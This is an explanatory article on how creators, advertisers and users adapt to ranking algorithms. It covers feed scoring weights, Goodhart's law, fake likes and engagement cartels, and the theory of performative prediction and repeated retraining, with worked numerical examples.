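# How advertisers, creators, platforms and political actors adapt to ranking algorithms and change their training data

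## How ranking systems learn from their own records

A ranking system is a program that scores items and orders or selects them for display. Such programs arrange the posts in a social media feed, the links on a search page and the advertisements beside both, and they select the sources for AI-written answers. Most depend on a statistical model that engineers fit to records of what the system showed, to whom, and what people did next. Those who supply the items benefit from ranking higher, so they work out what the system ranks highly and change what they supply. The platform then fits its next model to records of the changed items. Economists have known of a related problem since 1975, when it arose in efforts to control the money supply.

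### One post through a feed

Suppose a bicycle shop owner posts a video on mending a puncture, and a commuter opens the app that evening. Whether she sees the video depends on a series of steps, which X (2026), formerly Twitter, has published for its "For You" feed. The system first collects candidates: recent posts from accounts she follows, and posts from strangers that resemble ones she has responded to. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts and anything from accounts she has blocked. Careful scoring takes computing time, so the system can do it only for a small set of posts. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts Instagram's late ranking stage at a few hundred candidates per request.

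For each remaining post, a model predicts how likely the commuter is to respond in each of several ways. X's model produces fifteen such probabilities, including those of a like, a reply, a repost, a pause over the post, a block and a report. The inputs to such a model, called features, are measurable facts about the post, the viewer and the occasion, such as the length of the video, the language of its caption and the commuter's own history of likes. Some features result from earlier rankings. Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* that engineers rebuilding LinkedIn's feed model could discard about 80% of the old features but had to keep the ones that track how popular a post already is. Likes that a post collects in its first hour can therefore count towards its later scores.

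The system then combines the predictions into one number by weighted addition:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one kind of response, and each w is the weight the platform gives that response. X describes the weights for blocks, mutes and reports as negative, but its description includes no values. Twitter published values in 2023. According to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, a like counted half as much as a repost, and a reply counted as much as 27 reposts.

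Those weights have large effects. Suppose the model predicts a 5% chance that the commuter will like the puncture video, a 1% chance of a repost and a 0.2% chance of a reply. The video's score is 0.025 + 0.010 + 0.054 = 0.089. A rival post that provokes an argument about cycle helmets has a 2% chance of a like, 0.5% of a repost and 1% of a reply, so its score is 0.010 + 0.005 + 0.270 = 0.285. The rival post ranks well above the video, although the commuter is less than half as likely to like it.

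The weighted sum is the objective that the ranking maximises. The model learns how likely a reply is when engineers refit it on new records, but the company sets the objective, deciding for example that a reply should outweigh a like. According to Chen and colleagues, Instagram tunes its weights through live trials against a few headline metrics, and adding a new term to the formula is a configuration change that ships within hours. A rule that a producer has worked out correctly may therefore change by the next day.

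After sorting the candidates, the system shows the top ones and records what happens. The commuter watches the puncture video to the end and scrolls on without liking it. Her viewing that evening adds a few rows to the logged data, the record of what the system showed, to whom, and how people responded. A recorded outcome that the model learns to predict is called a label. The labels for this video are yes for a full view, no for a like and no for a reply. LinkedIn's engineers turn displays of a post into training examples, with labels such as a long pause, a like, a comment or a share. They keep a random tenth of the displays that drew no click. Hertel and colleagues report that they first trained the established model on three weeks of such records and then updated it daily with the newest ones.

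The log is a skewed sample. A post that nobody saw leaves no label, so the records cover only posts that earlier models ranked high enough for people to see. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan notes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) that people generally pay more attention to posts near the top, so a click on the first post partly reflects its position. The records also reflect viewers' habits. On Instagram, the predicted chance of a like has a rank correlation of 0.69 with the viewer's past rate of liking, so much of the prediction describes the viewer and would be the same for any post.

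Labels are also proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what the designer wants. A platform may want advertising revenue, or readers who are glad they visited. Narayanan argues that nobody has a good way to measure how much one placement contributes to goals like these, whereas the platform can see within seconds whether someone clicked. Before 2012 YouTube ranked videos by click rate, and clickbait thumbnails became ubiquitous. The company then switched to expected watch time, another proxy.

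### Why the records go out of date

A model fitted to last month's log is accurate for the mix of posts, viewers and responses in that log, which is called its training distribution. A change in the live mix is called distribution shift. Suppose puncture-repair videos were rare last month and viewers usually finished them. Many shops then make their own, viewers tire of them, and the features that were associated with a full view become associated with a skip. The model will overestimate how often viewers finish these videos until it is trained on new labels.

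This kind of shift is easy to find in production systems. *Knowledge-Geometry Decoupling* (2026) compares each day's interactions on an industrial platform with those of a fixed reference day, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure that is zero when two distributions match and grows as they separate. The divergence rose over the whole period without levelling off. Such shift makes older models less effective. In *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (2026), a component of an ad-ranking system lost 3.40 points of its measured gain when the engineers used a version six months old. *Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders* (2026) reports that retraining on small, carefully selected sets of recent interactions recovered a substantial part of the benefit of full retraining.

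None of this is evidence yet that producers adapt. The data would also change with the seasons, the news, and users joining and leaving, even if nobody had studied the ranking. A rising divergence is a good reason to retrain, but it doesn't show how much of the change producers caused. The standard test of a recommender doesn't show this either. Researchers usually train the model on one part of an old log and check its predictions against the rest. In *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems*, Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre (2025) object that this gives only a snapshot of a model that will keep being retrained.

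### Producers, and how they learn the rule

A producer is anyone who supplies items for the system to rank. Creators want reach, advertisers want sales, publishers want visits, and parties and politicians want votes. A platform's objective doesn't directly include any of these aims, but they all depend on ranking near the top. Strategic adaptation is a change in a producer's behaviour in response to what the ranking system rewards, or what the producer believes it rewards. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) gives a video's length, type and description as examples of features that a creator can adjust to rank higher.

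The definition includes belief because producers rarely see the rule itself. They infer it from several sources, and the most direct is what platforms publish. Twitter's March 2023 code release included the engagement weights, which was a first for a major social media platform according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (2023). The release left out the trained models and the user data behind them. Twitter kept the weights in a separate file because it adjusts them often, and it had already changed that file once when the essay appeared. X released new code on 20 January 2026, and PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* quotes Elon Musk's promise to release code every four weeks, with notes on what had changed.

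Leaks fill some of the gaps. Documents from the whistleblower Frances Haugen, for instance, helped Narayanan piece together the formula behind Facebook's 2018 ranking change. Specialists sell their interpretations of such material, as search engine optimisation consultants do for web pages, and some of this advice now comes as software. *x-algo*, a public code repository, contains a "growth playbook" and a tool that scores, improves and drafts posts, both derived from X's released source code. The repository shows that such advice is available, but not whether posts written with the tool rank any higher.

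Producers can also experiment, using the counts of likes and views under each post as feedback, but this feedback is very noisy. Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites figures from 2022 showing that, on average, the most viewed video on a TikTok account had 64 times the views of that account's median video. On YouTube the ratio was 40. He also cites a 2016 attempt to predict how often people would retweet a given tweet. The best model explained no more than half of the variance, and it did hardly better than a model that ignored the tweet's content and used only facts about the account. So if the puncture video takes off after the owner ends its caption with a question, he may well credit the question when he was just lucky. Some producers will adapt to ranking rules that don't exist, and their changes enter the log along with everyone else's.

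### Goodhart's law

In the early 1970s central banks increasingly set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had so far shown the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that July, the British economist Charles Goodhart concluded that a statistical pattern seen in past data "will tend to collapse" once policymakers try to use it for control. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers in 1976, identifies his paper on British monetary management as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on a central-banking blog, he calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation.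 The popular version, that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target, is Marilyn Strathern's 1997 restatement.

Clicks in a feed may be a fair guide to what readers value as long as nobody writes for clicks. Once a platform ranks by clicks, producers have a reason to raise them by whatever means is easiest, and clicks become a weaker guide to what readers value.

As a general statement the law leaves out most of what an engineer would need to know, beginning with who reacts and how far they go. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, work out a simple case. A statistician fits a linear prediction rule to honest records and makes the rule public. The people it will score next can each inflate a feature by an amount a, at a cost of (c/2)a², where c says how expensive the feature is to manipulate. If the rule gives that feature a positive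 weight β, inflating it adds βa to a person's score, and the difference between gain and cost is largest at

a = β/c.

People therefore make the largest changes to features that have a large weight and are easy to change. With β = 2 and c = 4, everyone adds half a unit to the feature, and every prediction comes out one unit too high. Rewording a caption is easier for the bicycle shop than making a better repair video, so the shop will probably change the caption first.

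Real feeds differ from this model in two ways. In the model, producers know the exact rule, while the shop owner has to guess it. The model also has one honest group followed by one manipulating group, with no retraining between them or afterwards. On a schedule like LinkedIn's, the owner's reworded caption can be in the training data the next day. Goodhart's remark can't be used to predict whether retraining will then catch up with the producers, reach a steady state with them, or lag behind them indefinitely.

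### The four links of the feedback loop

The feedback loop has four steps: deployment, response, logging and retraining. In the bicycle shop's case, the platform deploys a model that weights replies heavily. The owner responds by ending every caption with a question. The system logs the replies these captions draw. The platform retrains, and the new model predicts more replies for posts that end with a question, which gives the owner and his rivals a reason to ask more questions.

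Showing that adaptation changes what a ranking system learns requires evidence of all four links, and few people can observe them all. Platform engineers can observe deployment, logging and retraining, which Hertel and colleagues document at LinkedIn. Researchers who interview creators learn about the fourth link, the creators' response. Researchers who compare posts from before and after an announced ranking change observe deployment and response, but they usually have to assume that the altered posts reached the training data and changed the next model. Mathematical modelers assume every link and derive the consequences. A study is therefore stronger evidence for the loop when its researchers observed more of the four links and assumed fewer.

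## How strategic adaptation changes the training data

Each row of a ranking system's training data pairs an item's features, x, with a label, y, such as a click. Adaptation can change how common each kind of item is, written p(x), as when twice as many posts carry provocative headlines as the month before. It can also change the chance of the label given the features, written p(y|x), as when readers click on those posts less often than they used to.

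Statisticians call it covariate shift when the mix of items changes but the link between an item's features and its outcome does not. This is usually the milder problem because what the model learned about each kind of item remains true, though it may have few training examples of kinds that used to be rare. When the link changes, the model's predictions are wrong until engineers retrain it.

Producers can change the training data by altering an item's features without altering its value, by making different items, by corrupting the labels, or by joining or leaving the platform.

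### Altering features: the provocative headline

A hypothetical platform has 1,000 posts, 200 of them with provocative headlines. Half of those 200 are good, meaning that readers are glad to have read them. A quarter of the other 800 are good. A model trained on accurate quality labels will therefore rank posts with provocative headlines higher. Producers notice and add provocative headlines to 400 of the 800, changing nothing else. These 400 posts are typical of the 800, so 100 of them are good. Of the 600 posts that now have provocative headlines, 200 are good. The share of good posts among those with provocative headlines has fallen from 50% to 33%, while the share among posts without them is still 25%.

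Both the mix and the link have changed. Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Causal Strategic Classification*, prove the general result for features that have no effect on the label. The new link at any point is an average of the old links at the points the items came from, weighted by how many items came from each. In the example that gives

(200/600) × 50% + (400/600) × 25% = 33%.

A model retrained on quality labels will learn the new figure and give the headline less weight, which gives producers less reason to add one. But retraining doesn't recover the lost information, because the headline no longer distinguishes the original 200 posts from their 400 imitations. Horowitz and Rosenfeld point out that collecting more of the altered data can't remove this uncertainty.

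Now suppose that the label is a click and that the platform shows each post once. Readers click on 40% of provocative headlines and 20% of others, regardless of the quality of the post. The platform records 240 clicks before the change (80 on provocative headlines and 160 on others) and 320 afterwards (240 and 80). The gap between the two click rates is still 20 percentage points, so the retrained model gives the headline the same weight as before, and the 400 producers who kept plain headlines have the same incentive to switch. Clicks have risen by a third, but the number of good posts is still 300.

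Click and quality labels lead to different results because a provocative headline causes clicks but not quality. Horowitz and Rosenfeld show that when people change only features that cause the label, and those features are independent of the label's unobserved causes, the relationship between features and label stays the same and only the distribution of features changes. The click model already predicted clicks correctly, so retraining has no error to correct. Whether retraining corrects an adaptation or entrenches it therefore depends on the label.

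The independence condition matters in practice. If the original 200 posts also covered more popular topics, and no feature recorded the topic, the imitators' click rate would be below 40% and the learned gap would narrow somewhat.

### Making different items

The bicycle shop owner could also respond by making a better repair video. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) distinguishes causal features, such as how much a student studies, from proxy features, such as her class rank, which she can improve by switching schools. Only changes to causal features change the true outcome.

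New items always change the mix of features in the training data. They leave the link between features and outcomes unchanged only if the model's features capture whatever makes the new items better or worse. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) relies on an assumption of this kind when it treats strategic responses as covariate shift. It assumes that when people just below a threshold raise their features, their real qualifications rise too. This assumption can easily fail in a feed. If a creator records clearer commentary and no feature measures clarity, the new videos will hold viewers for longer than last month's videos with the same features, so the link will have changed as well as the mix.

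Even when the link between features and labels is stable, a model has little basis for its estimates if the new items are unlike anything in the log. Horowitz and Rosenfeld tested several training methods on public data about card fraud, with ten rounds of retraining. A model trained only on the unaltered records classified 66.7% of cases correctly, and plain retraining reached 75.8%. A method that accounted for both people's changes to their features and the effect of those changes on the labels reached 86.6%. Horowitz and Rosenfeld simulated the responses and generated the labels with their own model, so these figures compare training methods and don't measure how often real people adapt in this way.

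Research on creators also has more theory than measurement. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reviews mathematical models of how recommender systems change what creators make. Most of this work derives what creators would do if they competed for recommendations, and little of it measures what creators on real platforms did.

### Corrupting the labels

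Some producers change the record of how people responded to an item rather than the item itself. *Manipulating Twitter Through Deletions* (2022) describes a market for likes, shares and followers, and attributes the demand to ranking algorithms that favour popular items. It reviews earlier studies that found ordinary Twitter users colluding to retweet one another's posts, and farms selling likes for Facebook pages. *Influencer Cartels* (2024) describes Instagram groups whose members submit links to their own posts in a chat room to get engagement from the others, with software enforcing the rules. Many of the smaller influencers earn money based on their engagement, so a comment from another member increases their income as well as their reach.

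Practices like these at first change the link between features and likes, but not the mix of features. Suppose 100 people see the puncture video and 5 like it, and the owner then arranges 20 views with likes from a group. The log now holds 120 views and 25 likes, a rate of 21% for a video that 5% of its ordinary viewers liked. The model will associate the extra likes with the video's features, so it may also overestimate how much people will like honest repair videos of the same length and type. On a platform such as LinkedIn, where a post's popularity so far is a feature, the arranged likes also change the features recorded in later rows, and so change the mix.

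*Learning Product Rankings Robust to Fake Users* (2020) warns that when shops learn their product order from customers' behaviour, fake users can put unpopular products in the most visible positions. One defence it proposes is to draw conclusions more slowly when data are limited. Advertisers can affect labels in another way, because many report their own sales to the platform.

Theorists have mostly studied altered labels separately from altered features, so Podimata's survey leaves out the work on labels. But producers can alter both. The shop owner can rewrite a caption, which changes a feature, and also arrange some likes, which changes the labels.

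### Entering and leaving

A ranking system can also change who supplies items. *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) models a firm that screens job candidates with a classifier. Candidates who pass the screen must then take a costly test. For each group of candidates, the firm publishes the share of those passing the screen who turn out to be qualified. If a job is worth 1 to a candidate and the test costs her c, she applies when that share is at least c. With a cost of 0.4, a group with a published share of 45% applies and a group with 35% does not. Under mild conditions, the firm can determine which groups apply by adjusting the classifier.

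In that model, whole groups join or stay away, and the classifier's inputs identify each person's group. Their choices change the mix of people in the data but not the relationship between features and outcomes. Creators may instead sort themselves by a trait that the ranking model's inputs don't capture. Suppose professional mechanics and amateurs each post 100 repair videos with the same features, and viewers finish 60% of the mechanics' videos and 30% of the amateurs'. The model learns to predict a completion rate of 45% for these videos. If the mechanics leave because they earn too little from the views, the actual rate falls to 30%, so the relationship between features and completion has changed even though nobody altered a video.

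*Towards Content Provider Aware Recommender Systems* (2021) lists several ways creators respond to low exposure, including leaving, making less content and changing topic. All of these change which items the system can recommend. Departures may also affect the creators who stay. *Matching of Users and Creators in Two-Sided Markets with Departures* (2024) cites a study by Qian and Xie of the streaming platform Twitch, which found that when a star creator left, both the supply and the viewing of related content fell, and smaller creators of similar material put in less effort. This is evidence of how producers respond to a departure, but it doesn't show that the ranking caused the star to leave or that the next model changed.

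Averages also become misleading when creators quit. If those with plain headlines quit, the average headline becomes more provocative even if everyone who stays writes as before. Researchers have to follow the same creators over time to distinguish this from creators changing how they write headlines.

### Other changes that look like adaptation

The log holds labels only for posts that people saw. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) calls this skew exposure bias and notes that a missing response may mean that a person had no interest in an item or that she never saw it. The bias can reinforce itself, because a model that ranks long videos low collects few labels for them and may therefore keep underestimating them. To distinguish exposure bias from adaptation, a platform can compare uploads with displays. If shops upload as many long videos as before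 and the log contains fewer, the ranking caused the change in the log. If uploads have fallen too, the shops have changed what they supply.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ordinary drift, such as the effect of the seasons or the news, from the case where the deployed model determines the data. It describes this case with a distribution map from each model to the data it produces. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) likewise defines strategic behaviour as a shift that depends on the predictive model, through people's responses to it. The test is whether the change would have happened under a different model. Interest in puncture repair probably falls in winter whatever the ranking rewards, but a rush to make 30-second videos just after the platform starts to favour them probably wouldn't have happened otherwise. A single platform's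 log can't show what would have happened under a different model, because it records only what happened under the one that was running.

Audience taste can change the link between content and engagement without any action by producers. Dean and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model of boredom. A viewer's watch time is the video's quality multiplied by her attention span, and after each video her attention span becomes half its previous value plus that video's quality. If every video has quality q, her attention span settles at 2q and her watch time at 2q². If the quality of the feed then falls by half, except for one creator who stays at q, the viewer's attention span settles near q and that creator's watch time falls to about q², half of what it was. The creator's watch time fell because other people's videos got worse, but she may well mistake this for a change in the algorithm.

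Data poisoning is a deliberate attempt to damage or steer a model by feeding it false records. A shop owner who buys likes, by contrast, wants more views, and the damage to the model is a side effect. Some cases fit both descriptions, such as a seller who uses fake accounts to push a rival's product down the ranking. The false records may look identical in either case, and so may the harm. In *The Role of Fake Users in Sequential Recommender Systems*, a 2024 simulation study, recommendations for real users slowly and steadily worsened on two datasets as the share of fake users in the training data rose. On another dataset, one type of fake activity seemed to improve a standard accuracy measure.

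### Users who adapt

The people who use a feed adapt to it too. A listener may skip a song she enjoys because she doesn't want ten more like it, and the log records a dislike she doesn't feel. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested for this behaviour in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, using a music player they had built. They recruited 750 people and analysed 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or produced extreme values. Each participant listened for two five-minute sessions. The player picked songs at random for everyone, so differences between groups had to come from what the researchers told each group.

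The researchers told half the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the general public's taste in music. Before the second session, they also told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave a control group no such information.

Participants in the "likes" group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 in the "listening time" group. That is about 1.8 times as many, although the paper's abstract gives 1.9. The control group fell in between. Participants who expected recommendations liked or disliked 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, and skipped 3.0 more within the first five seconds.

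People may have pressed the buttons more only because the instructions mentioned them. Cen and colleagues reply that the "listening time" instructions said nothing about likes, yet that group used the buttons less than the control group did. This doesn't fully rule out the explanation, since people may just concentrate on whatever the instructions mention. The promise of recommendations is better evidence of strategic behavior, because it also increased the use of controls that no instruction mentioned, such as pause. But if people pressed "like" to get better recommendations, being told that likes matter should have had more effect on those who expected recommendations, and the researchers found no strong sign of this. They suggest that participants already believed likes were the best way to influence an algorithm.

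In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described adapting in this way on the platforms they normally use. The researchers had ChatGPT classify the written answers in ten separate sessions, and the results had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, so the figure is rough.

Listeners in the experiment labeled the same random songs differently depending on what they believed about the algorithm. The experiment only described an algorithm to them and had no live ranking model or retraining, so any effect on later models is an inference. Even so, a platform that tests a new ranking model and sees more likes can't be sure that users prefer its recommendations, because users may be working harder to correct them.

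Producers want a higher rank, while users generally want better matches and may give false labels to get them. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, hoping to hear more punk. The label misstated the participant's opinion of the song but correctly indicated an interest in the genre.

### Cases on the boundary

A model can change the data even if nobody adapts to it. *Stochastic optimization with decision-dependent distributions* (2020) gives the example of a bank that uses a classifier to approve loans. The bank's decisions affect the population's credit scores, and therefore its next dataset, even if no applicant manipulates anything. When people do adapt to a model, their response can be strategic without being devious. *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) covers any shift that results from people's choices after a model goes live, whether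 or not they act with malice.

A creator who has never heard of a ranking algorithm may notice that videos opening with a close-up of the finished repair get many views, and open hers the same way. On a strict reading this isn't strategic adaptation, because she has no belief about what the system rewards. But the format may have become popular because the ranking favoured it, and under another model she might have copied a different one. If so, her video is part of the feedback loop, and its rows in the log look just like those of a creator who studied the algorithm carefully. If the platform announced that it would stop favouring close-ups, the informed creator could change at once, while the copier would change only after other formats had visibly started to succeed.

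Strategic adaptation can change the training data even when the deployed model stays the same. Suppose a false rumour spreads among creators that the system favours captions ending in a question. Creators add questions to rank higher, which changes the mix of captions in the log. Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data, and a rumour that spreads between those times breaks the assumption. In their framework the change would count as drift, even though it came from strategic adaptation.

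## What happens when the model is retrained

Over repeated retraining, the model and producers' responses to it can settle down, swing back and forth, or move steadily further from where they began. Theorists can predict which will happen under given assumptions, but few of those assumptions come from measurements of real producers. Their work starts from a simpler case, in which a designer publishes one rule and keeps it.

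### One rule and the best response to it

Brückner and Scheffer (2011) were among the first to treat the problem as a game with a leader and a follower, according to *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020). They had in mind spam filters, where the designer commits to a rule and spammers then rewrite their messages to get past it. Economists call a game with this order of moves a Stackelberg game. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, gave the problem its name and a standard form.

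In their version, a designer publishes a classifier f, which gives each set of features x the value 1 (accept) or −1 (reject). The people it classifies, whom theorists call agents, know the rule. An agent can change her features from x to y at a cost c(x, y), and she picks the y that maximises

f(y) − c(x, y).

Going from rejection to acceptance raises f by 2, so a rejected agent changes her features only if she can reach an accepted point for less than 2. The designer wants to classify agents correctly by their original features and chooses f with these changes in mind.

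Hardt and colleagues illustrate this with school admissions. The number of books in a household correlates with a child's success at school, but parents who know that the school counts books can buy more of them. Suppose a school wants children from homes with at least 100 books, and each book costs a family 0.04 in the units above. If the school requires 100 books, every family that owns more than 50 will buy enough to qualify. The school does better to require 149. A family with 100 books then buys the 49 more it needs, because they cost 1.96. A family with 99 would need 50 more, which cost 2, so it doesn't buy them. The school now accepts exactly the families it wanted, although many of them have to buy books they have no use for.

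To set the bar at 149, the school has to know what books cost and find the best rule, which is easy here but not in general. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for "separable" costs, which include any case where each state has a price and an agent pays only for moving to a more expensive one. They also proved that for general costs, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so an efficient method probably doesn't exist. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* objects that separable costs always make it free to move between two points in at least one direction. That is reasonable for books, which a family can throw away, but switching between comedy and repair videos takes a creator effort in either direction.

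Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. The method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the assumed costs were quite inaccurate. The reviews were real, but the researchers modelled the costs and the gaming.

### Retraining as a series of responses

A platform rarely knows what each change would cost each producer, so it can't work out the best rule in advance as the school did. It retrains instead. Perdomo and colleagues describe this with their distribution map D(θ), the data that result when the platform deploys the model with parameters θ. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly that model predicts a record z. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data it brings about itself:

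PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over records z from D(θ).

Changing θ changes both the predictions and the data. Ordinary retraining takes account only of the predictions. In each round it picks the model that best fits the data from the previous one, a procedure called repeated risk minimisation:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over records z from D(θₜ).

In the example of the provocative headlines with accurate quality labels, a post with such a headline was at first 25 percentage points more likely to be good, and 400 producers copied the headline. Suppose the number of imitators stays proportional to this gap, so that producers drop the headline when it earns them less. At the first retraining the gap is 8.3 points, and only 133 imitators remain. With fewer imitators the headline is a better signal, so the gap at the next retraining is 15 points. Further rounds give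 11.4, 13.1 and 12.2, and the gap converges to 12.5 points, with 200 imitators. Retraining then returns the same model, which is therefore performatively stable.

A performatively optimal model has the lowest possible performative risk. In strategic classification, the special case in which agents' best responses determine D(θ), the performative optimum is the designer's best rule, such as the school's bar of 149. Retraining doesn't generally find a performatively optimal model.

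Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show the difference between the model that retraining settles on and the optimal one. A feature X is either 1 or −1, and the outcome Y is 1 with probability ½ + μX + εθX, and otherwise 0. Here μ is the link between feature and outcome that would exist anyway, and ε is the strength of the prediction's effect on the outcome. The model predicts ½ + θX, and the loss is the squared error. With μ = ε = 0.2, the link in data collected under a model θ is 0.2 + 0.2θ, and retraining sets the next θ to that value. Starting from 0, retraining gives 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and tends to μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. The loss, counting the prediction's effect on the outcome, is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.333.

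When X is 1, the stable model predicts a 75% chance, and the outcome happens 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts 83%, and the outcome happens 77% of the time. Its prediction is too high, but its average loss is slightly lower (0.183 compared with 0.188) because the higher prediction makes the outcome less random. If a platform started with the optimal model and kept retraining it, the prediction would fall to 77% and then towards 75%.

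The prediction in the coin example is self-fulfilling. It changes the outcome while X stays the same, since nobody games a feature. Perdomo and colleagues compare this to a bank that expects a customer to default, charges her more interest, and so makes default more likely. A feed may have a similar effect when it puts a post with a high predicted click rate at the top, where people are more likely to click. Because the prediction in the coin example strengthens the link between X and the outcome, the models approach the stable point from one side. In the headline example, each new model overshot that point because imitation had weakened the headline as a signal.

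### Why retraining can converge

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model. They call a distribution map ε-sensitive if two models that differ by a distance d produce datasets that differ by at most εd. The difference between datasets is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that records would have to move to turn one dataset into the other. The loss has to be β-smooth, which means that its slope changes by at most β per unit of change in the model or the data. It also has to be γ-strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards by at least γ everywhere as the parameters vary. Retraining then converges to a single stable model whenever

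ε < γ/β.

The proof compares two models after one round of retraining. If the models differ by d, their datasets differ by at most εd. The slopes of the two average losses that the platform minimises therefore differ by at most βεd at any point. Because the loss curves upwards by at least γ, this difference can move its minimum by at most βεd/γ. Each round therefore multiplies the distance between the models by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is below 1, retraining is a contraction, which means it has exactly one fixed point and converges to it from any starting model. In the coin example the ratio is 0.2, so the distance from the stable model falls from 0.25 to 0.05, 0.01 and 0.002 over three rounds.

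*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) shows that this rate is the best possible under these assumptions. It constructs a problem in which retraining closes the distance no faster than the ratio εβ/γ allows.

The condition also links stability to how hard features are to manipulate. In a model like Hennessy and Goodhart's, where c measures that difficulty, sensitivity is 1/c, so retraining is more likely to be unstable when features are easy to change, like the words of a caption.

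If a small change in the model can cause a large change in the data, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the model is a single number between 0 and 1, its prediction of an outcome. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is ½ or more, and 1 if it is less. A platform that deploys a prediction of 1 sees only 0s, so it retrains to 0. It then sees only 1s and retrains to 1, and so on forever. No model is stable, because every prediction causes an outcome that contradicts it. The best prediction is ½, with a squared error of ¼, while each retrained model has an error of 1. If the loss is a straight line instead of a curve, retraining can also alternate between 1 and −1, however weakly the data respond to the model.

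Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on more realistic data by simulating a bank that keeps updating a credit-scoring model. They started from real records of 18,357 people, about 45% of whom had defaulted. Simulated applicants could change three of the ten features: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open, and how many real estate loans they had. Applicants shifted each feature in the direction that lowered their predicted risk, by ε times the model's weight on that feature. These changes were pure gaming because they didn't affect an applicant's chance of defaulting.

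Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. In a version with only two features, a large ε made the models oscillate. The theoretical conditions for convergence were stricter than necessary. A procedure that takes one small step towards the best fit in each round converged for small values of ε, even though none of the values tested met the theorem's condition for it. But the researchers chose how the simulated applicants would respond, so the simulation doesn't measure how sensitive real applicants are.

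### How far a stable model can be from the best one

Perdomo and colleagues also prove a bound on the distance between a stable model and an optimal one. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of change in the data, the two models are at most 2Lε/γ apart. A platform whose producers barely respond therefore loses little by retraining without anticipating their responses. When producers respond strongly, ε is large and the bound guarantees little.

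Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, give an example with a large gap. A model predicts a number, and raising the prediction by one unit raises the average outcome by m and its spread by s. If only the average responds, retraining finds the optimum. If the spread responds too, the stable model's loss exceeds the optimal loss by a fraction

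s²/(1 − m)².

With m = s = 0.5, the stable model's loss is twice the optimal loss. Retraining fits the model to the average of the latest data but doesn't account for how the model's own prediction makes the outcomes more scattered. An optimal model would predict the average less accurately but cause less scatter. In the coin example, by contrast, a bolder prediction makes the outcome less variable.

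Kabra and Patel can remove this gap by penalising large parameters, but to set the penalty the platform needs to know how its data change in response to the model. They concede that the fix is impractical without good estimates of that change.

If the platform retrains on the same limited number of records each round, the model keeps jittering around the stable point, however many rounds there are. When only the average responds, and m is 0.5, the long-run squared error is a third larger than sampling noise alone would cause, because each round's error also affects the next round's data. Collecting more records in each successive round removes the jitter. So does penalizing changes to the model more heavily each round, but this would also make the platform slower to follow real changes in taste.

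People may also behave differently when the designer anticipates their responses. *Learning in Reverse Causal Strategic Environments with Ramifications on Two Sided Markets* (Somerstep, Sun and Ritov, 2024) studies a hiring model in which workers decide whether to pay to become skilled, and employers then see a noisy test of their skill. One employer keeps adjusting the pass mark to suit the current workforce, and the mark may eventually stabilise. Another sets the pass mark by anticipating how it will affect workers' decisions to train. The employer that anticipates earns more, and under certain conditions more workers become skilled. In simulations of a more detailed labour market, however, anticipation reduced workers' total welfare.

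Workers in this model change the outcome itself, which then changes their features. Somerstep and colleagues apply the same idea to creators, whose choice of content later affects likes and comments. In both cases, "optimal" means optimal for whoever chose the loss, so whether a stable or optimal model is good for readers depends on the platform's objective.

### Cut-offs and the use of old data

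Producers on a ranked feed may respond to changes in the model in jumps. The feed shows only the top few of several hundred candidates, so a tiny change in the weights can push the last visible post out of view. A producer who gains nothing by ranking 50th instead of 60th may change nothing until the top ten is within reach, and then change a lot. The agents in Hardt and colleagues' model also behave this way, since they move only when the cost of being accepted is less than the benefit, which the model sets at 2. In a large population, these jumps can partly smooth out because producers with different costs switch at different points, though producers who all follow the same published advice may switch together.

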